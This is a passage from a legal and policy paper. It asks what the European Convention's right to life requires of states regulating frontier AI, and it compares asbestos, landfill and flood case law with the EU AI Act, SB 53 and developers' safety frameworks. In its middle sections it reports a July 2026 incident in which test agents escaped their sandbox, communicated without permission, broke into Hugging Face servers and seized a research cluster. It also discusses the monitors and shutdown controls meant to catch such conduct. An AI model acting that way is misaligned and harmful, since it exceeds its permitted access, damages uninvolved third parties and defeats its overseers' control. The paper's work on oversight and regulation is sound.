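- assign responsibility for the risks within the company, and report serious incidents.

The most important step here is deciding how much risk is acceptable. The developer makes that decision using criteria it sets and must justify, and it must leave a margin for error. It then undertakes not to continue developing, releasing or using a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The AI Office sees the developer's reasoning but does not have to approve it first.

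This resembles a safety case without the regulator's acceptance. On the test proposed above, it probably still counts as compulsory, because Article 55 binds the company whatever its framework says, and the Commission can demand more. A company that does not sign the Code must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. Much depends on whether the Commission is willing to tell a developer that its idea of acceptable risk is wrong.

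California's SB 53 gives developers more freedom. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, which safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The Act prescribes these topics but lets the developer decide how much protection to provide. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design suitable practices while government bodies verify their claims. They note that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail matters because a vague framework is hard to break.

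New York's RAISE Act will take much the same approach from January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by setting a state minimum standard. It forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the meaning of "unreasonable" was open to dispute. The amended Act, which follows SB 53, is not known to have kept this ban.

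OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both SB 53 and the European rules. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, the risk that models it uses internally might evade oversight. When it announced the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work and included practices that went beyond the law. The company can presumably drop those practices without breaking either law.

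Two months later, models in training and testing caused the company's most serious known incident. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions between May and July and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. Rules that focus on released models can miss training and testing, when the developer knows least about what it has built.

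OpenAI has since proposed stricter rules for this period. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". It doubted that arguments about AI could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways as they improve. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the proposal might not be enough, but that carrying it out fully would be a great improvement.

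By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that they were slowing its releases. However, the reviewers it named were an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The offshore and nuclear systems depend on an outsider who can reject the operator's safety case. Without one, a safety case may improve the company's own decisions, but it remains voluntary. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

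The White House Accord is voluntary, and a company that withdrew from it would break no law. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. These arrangements are sensible, and OpenAI's safety cases are not known to provide for an external auditor.

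| Instrument | Who writes the detailed measures? | Who decides which risks are acceptable? | Can the developer weaken the protection alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer, following the Code's steps | Developer, but the Commission can object | Only within the limits of Article 55 |
| SB 53 | Developer, on topics set by the Act | Developer | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
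| RAISE Act as amended | Developer, much as under SB 53 | Developer | Probably, on similar terms |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Developer | Developer | Yes |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Yes |

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, helped invent them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023, counts twelve examples, and notes that developers may revise their policies as they learn more about the risks. In one of the best known, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

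Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published roadmaps and risk reports instead. A government that had counted on the pledge would have lost that protection without itself deciding anything.

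How much of the pledge would have survived under other arrangements depends on who could have stopped the change. If the pledge had been part of the framework required by SB 53, Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and justify it within 30 days, but California could not have rejected it. Under the European Code, Anthropic would have had to send the revised framework to the AI Office and would still have had to mitigate systemic risks. The Commission could have demanded further measures if it thought the new policy inadequate. A regulator with the power to accept or reject safety cases could have held Anthropic to its pledge until the regulator was satisfied with the replacement. If a statute had prohibited training without specified safeguards, rewriting the pledge would not have changed Anthropic's legal obligations.

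Anthropic's change of mind was not necessarily irresponsible. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while its rivals carry on, without making the world safer. A pledge that depends on one company's willingness to fall behind is therefore likely to fail when it is most needed. This is a good reason for the state to impose the same rule on every developer within its jurisdiction.

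Companies also tighten their rules voluntarily. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the July incident and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI later held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's standards. These decisions probably made people safer, and they came faster than any legislature could have acted, but the difficulty under Article 2 is that OpenAI could have decided otherwise.

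### Should developers write their own rules?

Developers know the most about their models, and they can change a policy in weeks. Ziosi and colleagues warn that officials who write technical rules too early may commit everyone to methods that do not work, but they accept that waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence needed for better rules. *Brincat* gives some support to the argument that developers can act faster than governments, since the Maltese government took decades to write suitable rules for asbestos.

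The Court's case law leaves room for requiring companies to write and follow their own frameworks. States may choose how they meet their Article 2 obligations, and a voluntary code may supplement binding rules, as in *Hardy and Maile*. A government could argue that it has chosen this means of regulating a technology that changes quickly.

Still, developers' knowledge is a reason for them to help write the technical measures, but not a reason for them to decide how much risk other people must bear. Operators who know an activity well can also miss its dangers. The Maltese yard had worked with asbestos for decades and relied on flimsy masks. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July.

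Speed is a better argument for letting developers set the rules, but the state can keep most of that speed by putting the goals and the duty to meet them in the statute and leaving the technical methods to documents that are easier to revise. The developer could adopt stricter measures immediately and would need the regulator's agreement only to relax them. This would delay some harmless changes, which seems reasonable for an activity that could kill many people.

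Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin more modestly. They observe that outsiders can usually question a laboratory, warn it or publish their concerns, but cannot stop it. They would first ask companies to publish who can halt a project and whether anyone has used or tested that power. Contracts would later give an outsider the authority to stop a project, and legislation would make the arrangements permanent. They note that banking supervision also began by agreement and became binding only later. This approach may be realistic in a country whose legislature will not act, but a Convention state that accepts that frontier AI is hazardous cannot safely rely on publication alone, because Article 2 already requires it to make protective measures compulsory.

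Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. Common standards would make it harder for one company to lower its own. A government could make them law, but unless it did, the companies could still weaken them together.

Safety cases reviewed by a regulator seem the most suitable model for frontier AI, because they use the developer's knowledge without giving the developer the final decision. But safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway.

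A reviewer must therefore have the expertise to recognise a bad argument and the independence to reject it. Many governments may not be ready for this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them stronger in institutions than in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for tasks such as reducing risks and controlling deployment. If a regulator cannot yet judge a safety case, it may protect people better with a few simple rules it can check, such as keeping models in training off the internet, than with a long document it has to take on trust.

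## What protective and security measures must operators be made to take?

Regulations on a hazardous activity must make "practical measures" compulsory, but *Öneryıldız* does not list them. The best guide to what the Court expects is its reasoning in paragraphs 101 to 107 about the lack of a gas-extraction system at the Ümraniye tip.

### Four questions about a safeguard

The Court's reasons for blaming Turkey fit into four questions. The Court did not set them out as a test, and it was discussing the operational duty, but a regulator could ask them about almost any safeguard:

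1. Did the authorities know about the hazard, or ought they to have known?
2. Did a workable remedy exist, and did people in the field know of it?
3. Was its cost reasonable?
4. Did the authorities have the power to act?

Turkey could hardly deny knowing about the methane. A month after the explosion, Ümraniye District Council told the press, "We knew it and were expecting it", and blamed the city council and the government.

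Drains were an equally familiar remedy, and Turkish regulations required them. But those regulations dated only from 14 March 1991, when the tip had been in use for almost twenty years. The European Court of Human Rights criticised the city council for taking no urgent measures "either before or after" that date. The legal requirement strengthened the case against Turkey, but its earlier absence did not excuse the failure to act. This matters for AI, where few laws name a particular safeguard. The Court also found it enough that drains "could have been an effective measure", without proof that they would have prevented the explosion.

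The Court gave no cost figures. Turkey had pointed to the large sums it was investing in modern waste sites, but planning a better system did not excuse the lack of a fairly cheap measure in the meantime. The local council eventually covered the tip with earth and installed air ducts, so it is hard to believe that ventilation was ever unaffordable.

The fourth question was also easy to answer, since the measures fell "precisely within the powers conferred on the authorities". In the Court's view, the authorities had all the more reason to act because they had set up the site and authorised its operation. Instead, they argued over who was responsible. When the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip, the city council objected that his district had done nothing to decontaminate it.

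For methane, the answer to all four questions was yes. In a harder case, a state might escape responsibility by showing that the measure would have been ruinously expensive. It should not escape by showing that its officials had no power to act, because the state decides what powers they have, and the fault would then lie in its framework.

### Keeping people away from a hazard

Some hazards cannot be removed. A transformer must carry a dangerous voltage to work, so operators have to protect people by keeping them out. This is why the Court asked about marking and regular checks in *Iliya Petrov*, which concerned a boy and an unlocked transformer. The checks matter as much as the lock, because a door left open gives no protection until an inspector notices it.

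The boy went in voluntarily, but that need not excuse the state, just as Turkey could not blame the families at Ümraniye for settling beside the refuse. An operator whose equipment stands in a children's park has even less excuse for failing to expect that children might enter.

Limits on who may use an AI model's most dangerous capabilities control access to a hazard, like the transformer's door. But an AI agent, meaning a model that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by itself, may also harm people who have never used it, as the refuse did when it came down the slope onto the houses. A rule that only restricted who could use the model would not address this danger, so the developer also has to contain the model.

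### Who are "all those concerned"?

The French text of *Öneryıldız* refers to any person concerned, which suggests that the rules may have to reach well beyond the company that trains a model. By analogy, they could cover at least four groups.

The developer has the most control because it holds the model and decides under what conditions to train, test and release it. A testing contractor may receive a version with some safeguards switched off, and can then do as much damage through carelessness as the developer could. A hosting company, which runs other people's models and programs on its computers, can cut off a customer and may be the first to notice strange activity. A business that deploys a model decides what the model can access and change. A hospital that lets a model change prescriptions, for example, creates a danger that the developer may know nothing about.

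The July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how quickly an AI test can affect outsiders. The company's agents misused software from a supplier, JFrog, inside OpenAI's research environment. They then reached Hugging Face, as well as a test application that a customer was running on the hosting platform Modal and a user's account at another company. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Modal confirmed that its platform itself remained secure. These outsiders had no part in OpenAI's test or say in how OpenAI ran it.

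Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 place their safety duties on the developer. Contractors and hosting companies may have duties under general cybersecurity law or their contracts with the developer. A contract is a weak substitute for regulation because the developer can agree to relax it.

When duties are spread widely, the groups that hold them can quarrel, as the councils at Ümraniye did. A sensible AI law would give each group the duties it can carry out but make one group responsible for the whole operation. During training and testing, that should normally be the developer.

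### What the AI laws compel

Four kinds of safeguard come up most often in discussions of frontier AI.

**Protecting the weights.** A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's restrictions, and nobody can force the thief to return every copy. Protecting them means keeping few copies, encrypting those copies and giving few people access. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected models into restricted storage, removed the copies left elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys.

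**Isolation.** Developers train and test agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside.

**Limiting access.** A developer can check who its users are, make a released model refuse dangerous requests, or reserve the strongest version for people it has vetted.

**Being able to stop** requires a technical means of halting every running copy and a person who has the authority to use it and knows when to do so.

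| Safeguard | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Developer must describe and follow its own measures for unreleased models |
| Isolation in training and testing | No specific rule; may follow from the duty to mitigate systemic risks | No specific rule; the developer's framework must deal with risks from internal use |
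| Limiting access | Left to the developer, under the same duty | Left to the developer's framework |
| Being able to stop | The Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall; no known duty to build a means of shutting down | No known duty |

New York's amended RAISE Act is similar to SB 53, and the White House Accord imposes no obligations. California came closer to a rule on stopping in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

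Protecting the model weights is the only measure that both laws treat as a separate subject. The EU requires the protection to be "adequate", and California holds developers to whatever they have promised. The Turkish rule on drains was far more definite, because an inspector could have walked round the tip and seen that it had no drains.

The AI rules are weakest on isolation. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, but a model that a company never intends to release may fall outside the Act's duties. SB 53 is better because it covers internal use, although only where the risk meets its high threshold for a catastrophe. A developer could argue that a poorly isolated test fell below that threshold.

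### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had reduced their usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company had never meant to release, and some came from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up. They communicated with one another without permission, got out onto the internet and looked for the answers in other people's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data. On 19 July, agents also took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI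 reported no effect on its customers' data.

The incident is not an Article 2 case, because nobody is known to have been hurt and OpenAI is based in the United States. But a similar intrusion into a hospital could kill people, and the four questions help show what a Convention state would have to explain if one happened in its territory.

One of OpenAI's teams noticed the agents' forbidden communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity disabled an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but by the next day the agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from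 the company's report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI replied, in effect, that the leaders handling the July alarm had not understood what the agents' communication meant. A similar defence would have failed for Turkey in *Öneryıldız*, because the Court looked at what its authorities knew collectively. But public bodies ran the rubbish tip in that case, and Article 2 depends on what the state knew or ought to have known. An engineer's observation inside a private company does not count as the state's knowledge unless it reaches an official. The case against a state would therefore rest mainly on "ought to have known". That case is stronger now than in May, because incidents of this kind are public and Ziosi and colleagues expect them to become more frequent and more serious.

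The account of the early warnings comes largely from OpenAI. The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore left out the weeks when stopping the tests would have done the most good.

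OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This looks very much like the missing drains, although OpenAI's claim is about the system in use at the end of August, which may have been better than the one available in early July.

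Isolation is less clear-cut. The agents exploited flaws that nobody had discovered, so OpenAI could not have fixed them in advance. It could, however, have run the tests without any outside connection, which is a crude but well-known measure in computer security. On 20 July it did at first block all outgoing traffic from the research environment.

OpenAI found that its normal product settings could make models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during these tests, but using them would have prevented the tests from measuring the models' full abilities. Monitoring interferes much less with this measurement, because it can alert somebody to what a model is doing while leaving its abilities intact. A regulator could therefore let developers relax some safeguards for a test, on condition that they strengthen monitoring and isolation.

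OpenAI has not said what the missing monitoring would have cost. It says that its wider response, which included pausing some training, caused significant costs and delays. That does not show the cost of prevention, just as the cost of the rescue operation at Ümraniye does not show the cost of drains. Monitoring one group of tests, or suspending them for longer in early July, would have been much cheaper. The Court is also mainly concerned about a disproportionate burden on the state, which would have had to make and enforce a rule, though a state must take some account of what its rules cost companies.

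OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but by its own account it lacked clear enough rules about when staff should raise an alarm and who could halt a run. A government would be in a worse position, because officials who learned of such a danger while it was developing might be able to do little more than contact the company. The European Commission's powers mainly concern models on the market, Britain's AI Security Institute cannot forbid a test or a release, and California is not known to have a power to halt a test.

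OpenAI's corrective steps are substantial. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during tests or training by trial and reward. It is also separating risky work more thoroughly from the internet and from the rest of its network. For the most severe alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a rule like this had been in force on 27 June, it might well have prevented the break-in.

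OpenAI set all of these rules itself and can change them. But they would give a Convention state a good first draft of a regulation, because they are specific, an inspector could check them, and a leading company has shown that it can work with them.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests. On the second question, a misconfigured test is usually an easier case than OpenAI's. If the right setting existed and somebody failed to use it, the remedy was known and probably cost almost nothing. The closest comparison is the open door in *Iliya Petrov*, and the obvious rule is a compulsory check, preferably by a second person, before an agent starts work. Whether the state ought to have foreseen such mistakes is a harder question, but after disclosures by four of the leading developers, it would struggle to deny that it should have.

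### When no proven remedy exists

The most important difference between the tip and frontier AI is that engineers knew how to drain methane long before 1993, while nobody has an equally reliable way of making a highly capable model stay within its instructions. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, but it warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. Its technical report advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

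A government could argue that its duty is weaker in these circumstances, because it cannot be at fault for failing to require a remedy that scientists have yet to find. The Court does not demand the impossible, and an applicant must normally identify a reasonably available measure with a real prospect of reducing the harm. The applicant in *L.C.B.*, the leukaemia case, could not do so.

The argument is much weaker for an activity that the state permits than for a storm or an earthquake, because the state can refuse permission. *Öneryıldız* supports this view. The Court required measures that were "necessary and sufficient" to protect the residents, and if no safeguard is sufficient while the activity continues, stopping it may be the only measure left. The Court also faulted the city council for opposing even a temporary closure of the tip, although the Court finally relied on a different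 measure.

Even so, Article 2 does not appear to prohibit every hazardous activity that lacks a complete remedy. The Court is not known to have held that it does, and in *Vilnes* it declined to blame Norway for not banning the dangerous diving tables sooner. People still die on roads and in aeroplanes despite every reasonable precaution, and states may accept a remaining risk in return for the benefits. Frontier AI also has benefits, some of which may save lives, but the comparison with transport is imperfect because frontier AI has no long accident record to show how large the remaining risk is.

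The better view is that a state cannot be required to impose a solution that does not exist, but must still use the means it has to keep the danger small. It could limit how many agents run together, bar them from connecting to outside systems, or delay the next, more capable model until there is better evidence about the last one. OpenAI took a similar step when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it examined its models' behaviour. If such limits could not reduce a risk of mass deaths to a level the state could justify, refusing permission would be the only reasonable measure left. The case law does not specify how high the risk must be before that point.

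Although there is no proven remedy for problems with the model's own behaviour, developers can still encrypt the weights, disconnect a test from the internet and give someone the authority to stop the test. A government could not use the unsolved scientific problem to justify leaving these ordinary measures to the developer's choice.

An outright ban on dangerous tests could also leave models without proper examination. The July incident, for example, happened during a test intended to make later models safer. A state would do better to forbid the test until the developer can contain it, and to forbid release until the developer has carried it out. A company that could not contain the test would then have to delay release, even if its model was otherwise ready to sell.

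## What counts as adequate supervision?

A rule against dangerous tests protects people only if someone checks that developers obey it. Supervision is the last of the five subjects in the *Öneryıldız* formula, and the Court has found several states at fault for neglecting it.

### Ümraniye and Vladivostok

Many Turkish officials had some responsibility for the tip at Ümraniye, but the European Court of Human Rights found "no coherent supervisory system" to encourage those in charge to protect the public, and no adequate coordination between the authorities (paragraph 109 of the judgment).

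The Court did not define "coherent", but the facts explain its criticism. In paragraph 101 it refers to the departments "responsible for supervising and managing the tip", which suggests that the operators were largely checking themselves. The Prime Minister's Environment Office was outside the city council, but it only recommended improvements and asked to be told the outcome. The Court also saw signs of "a conflict of powers between different authorities, or indeed delaying tactics" in three councils' attempts to have the experts' report set aside.

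The European Court of Human Rights used almost the same words about Russia in *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012). The judgment describes two years of warnings before the flood of August 2001 near the Pionerskoye reservoir in Vladivostok. In June 1999 the water company told the city that it might have to release water urgently in heavy rain. That September an emergency commission found that the river channel was overgrown, full of rubbish and blocked by unauthorised dams, and that a large release would threaten an area with over 5,000 inhabitants. The commission called for a clear channel and a working alarm system. In May 2000 the city admitted that the channel was still overgrown, and in July 2001, a month before the flood, it recommended much the same measures.

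Russian officials had therefore inspected the river and described the danger correctly, but nobody made anyone do the work. A Russian court attributed this to the authorities' failure to divide responsibilities, which had let officials do nothing and shift the blame. The Strasbourg Court also found that Russia had no coherent supervisory system and had not shown enough coordination between its authorities. It added that carrying out their own decisions would not have placed an impossible burden on the authorities.

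### Making the rules work

In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal*, the hospital case, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights stated the duty in more general terms. Under paragraph 189, a state's duty to regulate includes ensuring the "effective functioning" of its rules through measures such as "supervision and enforcement". A state can therefore breach Article 2 by failing to enforce a statute, even if the statute itself is excellent.

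The judgment concerns medical care, which limits what else can be inferred from it. Strasbourg Observers (2018) describes it as an attempt to reconcile the Court's traditional reluctance in medical negligence cases with more demanding recent judgments. The Grand Chamber interpreted regulation broadly, but also held that a state is responsible for what hospital staff do only in very exceptional circumstances. One such circumstance is a systemic or structural failure that the authorities knew or ought to have known about. In *Aydoğdu v. Turkey*, for example, a premature baby died in a region whose hospitals had chronic, widely known problems.

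By analogy, one careless evaluation of an AI model would not normally put a state in breach, but a regulator that never had enough staff to read developers' reports might. The Court has not said that the strict conditions it uses in medical cases apply to hazardous activities, and it did not apply them a year earlier in *Cevrioğlu*, which concerned a building site.

### Inspecting a private operator

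The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cevrioğlu v. Turkey* (2016) is the most useful case for comparison with AI because the operator was private. According to the judgment, ten-year-old Erhan Cevrioğlu and a friend drowned in Antakya in February 1998 after falling into an unfenced hole eighteen metres from the nearest apartment building. The hole measured 5 by 15 metres, was two metres deep and regularly filled with rain. Erhan's father told investigators that neighbours had warned the owner, who replied that parents were responsible for their children's safety.

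Turkish law already required warning signs and wooden panels about two metres high around such a site. The father complained that nobody had ever inspected the site to enforce these rules. He did not challenge the rules themselves.

The Court asked Turkey which laws governed inspections but received no answer, so it looked for them itself. It found one provision that the state should inspect compliance with labour law, and another that called for frequent inspection of "dangerous work" without explaining the term. Experts in the Turkish proceedings had disagreed about whether the municipality had to inspect the site periodically or act only if it knew of a defect. The last expert report did not mention a duty to inspect.

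The Court concluded that Turkey lacked an adequate system with "a precise and compelling supervisory obligation". It said the safety rules' protection would be "illusory" without inspections. According to UK Inquest Law Blog's *More Art 2 Inquests required after public bodies' regulatory failures?*, the judgment confirms that Article 2 covers failures in the state's oversight of private companies.

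The judgment does not prescribe how often inspectors must visit or make the state liable for every accident. In *Pereira Henriques v. Luxembourg* (2003), a demolition case, the state avoided liability because it had a working system and nobody could have expected it to do more. The Court also accepted that some less dangerous activities may not need strict inspection. It was stricter in *Cevrioğlu* because members of the public, including children, had to live next to the danger.

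The need for inspection in this case came mainly from the danger to the public, although the permit helped to prove that the municipality knew about the site. A government that does not license AI developers might try to distinguish the case because the Court referred to sites for which the state issues permits, but this argument is weak.

### Seven working parts

The Court has never listed what a supervisor needs, but these cases suggest seven things:

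| Part | What the cases show |
|---|---|
| A responsible body | Russian authorities had not settled who maintained the river; Turkish experts disagreed about who had to inspect the building site |
| Access | Nobody inspected the site in Antakya |
| Technical skill | The rules must take account of an activity's technical aspects, and inspectors need the resources for their task |
| Independence | Departments at Ümraniye both managed and supervised the tip |
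| Power to order changes | The Environment Office made a recommendation, and the city council opposed it |
| Follow-up | Officials in Vladivostok repeated the same advice for almost two years |
| Coordination | The councils at Ümraniye quarrelled over who should act |

Independence has the least support in the case law. The Court expressly requires investigations after a death to be independent, but has said much less about whether routine inspections must be. Still, a supervisor that depends on the operator can hardly be effective, and a state would struggle to defend such an arrangement after an accident.

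### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office probably has the widest powers of any public body that supervises frontier developers. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office handles general-purpose models directly, under three articles of the Act:

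- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer.
- Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
- Article 93 lets the Commission request corrective measures, up to and including withdrawal of the model.

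On paper, this provides a responsible body, access to models and a power to order changes. The Office has started by using its Article 91 power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably a mistake because the press had reported the requests three days earlier.

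Some of the questions concerned the weaknesses that the July incident at OpenAI had exposed. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor released models.

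Companies must reply to the Commission's requests, but Euractiv reports that one that fails to do so risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second request. This seems fair to companies but could be slow in an emergency.

The number of requests makes safety supervision look more extensive than it is. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, but according to Mondaq, the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and training data. The Commission has not said how many developers received questions about safety.

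The Office's most serious weakness is that it may act too late. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The Act will apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers doubt even that, because they read the Act as covering only models already on the market.

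If the Commission is right, the Office could investigate an escape but could not insist on checking beforehand whether the developer had isolated the test properly. In *Cevrioğlu*, the Court wanted inspections because they could reveal a missing fence before a child drowned. A supervisor that can act only after an accident does not meet that need, however wide its powers are. The gap is narrower for models already on the market and for companies that have signed the Code of Practice.

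The Office's access to buildings is also limited. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview people, but only for certain AI systems, such as those a developer builds on its own model. The Office could apparently inspect a company because of its chatbot, but not because of a model still in training. Many of the most important premises are in the United States, where EU inspectors have no authority.

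The Office employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and not all of them supervise frontier models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks this is far too few for the risks. The Office also needed months to get Anthropic's Mythos model for testing because of American export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Office's access to models therefore depends partly on a foreign government's consent.

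The Commission is trying to improve its technical skill. It can consult a scientific panel of 60 experts, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, which would reduce its reliance on developers' own results. But advisers cannot replace permanent staff, who have to read the replies, notice what is missing and check months later whether a company has done what it promised.

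Coordination will be hardest where two authorities' responsibilities meet. If a hospital uses a system that another company has built on a frontier model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority normally supervises the system. Each could reasonably assume the other was dealing with a fault, as officials did in Vladivostok. The Act provides for cooperation, but after a death the Court would ask whether the two authorities had cooperated.

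### Supervision in the American laws and proposals

American states have relied more on disclosure and private auditors. New York's RAISE Act places its supervising office in the Department of Financial Services, which already oversees banks and insurers. This gives the state a clearly responsible body with experience in supervision, though not in AI. It is unconfirmed whether the office will be able to enter a laboratory or test a model, and there are no firm figures for its staff or budget.

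Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An annual audit can show whether a company keeps proper records and follows its own framework, but it is poorly suited to catching a fault that develops in a few weeks, as the one at OpenAI did between May and July 2026.

California has considered two ways of organising private supervision. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. The state would learn from enrolment who the auditors are, but not whether they are competent.

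Anthropic's draft federal bill combines private evaluators with a public authority. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer. They would have to tell the department within 72 hours about any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. That is a long time for an AI agent. The intrusion at Hugging Face was over within three days, so a report that met the deadline could have come too late.

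| Supervisor | Access | Relation to the developer | Power to order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents and models | Public authority | Yes, through the Commission |
| New York's office | What developers must file; more is unconfirmed | Public authority | Unconfirmed |
| Illinois auditors | Annual audit; details unconfirmed | Private; method of payment unconfirmed | None known |
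| Certifiers under SB 813 (2025) | Depends on the certifier's terms | Private, designated by the state | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Evaluators in Anthropic's draft | Regular reviews | Private, registered with the government | None; they report to the Department of Commerce |
| Embedded evaluators | Permanent, like an employee's | Private, working inside the company | None |

### Evaluators inside the company

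Embedded evaluators have the best access. In September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An evaluator already embedded at OpenAI might have heard about the strange network traffic there in May, whereas METR and Redwood Research came in only afterwards.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would call evaluators embedded in a company independent only if the company neither pays them nor has authority over them. They define control as the ability to detect a problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the damage. Embedded evaluators have at most the first two of these abilities.

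People who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions. For this reason, the American nuclear regulator limits how long the inspectors it stations at power plants stay at one plant. Because the regulator employs them, inspectors who find a fault can call on its legal powers. A Convention state could copy this arrangement by placing its own officials in laboratories, or by requiring private evaluators to report directly to the regulator without asking the company first.

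The present commitments are also voluntary, so a company could end the access just when an evaluator had become inconvenient.

### May a state leave supervision to auditors whom the developer pays?

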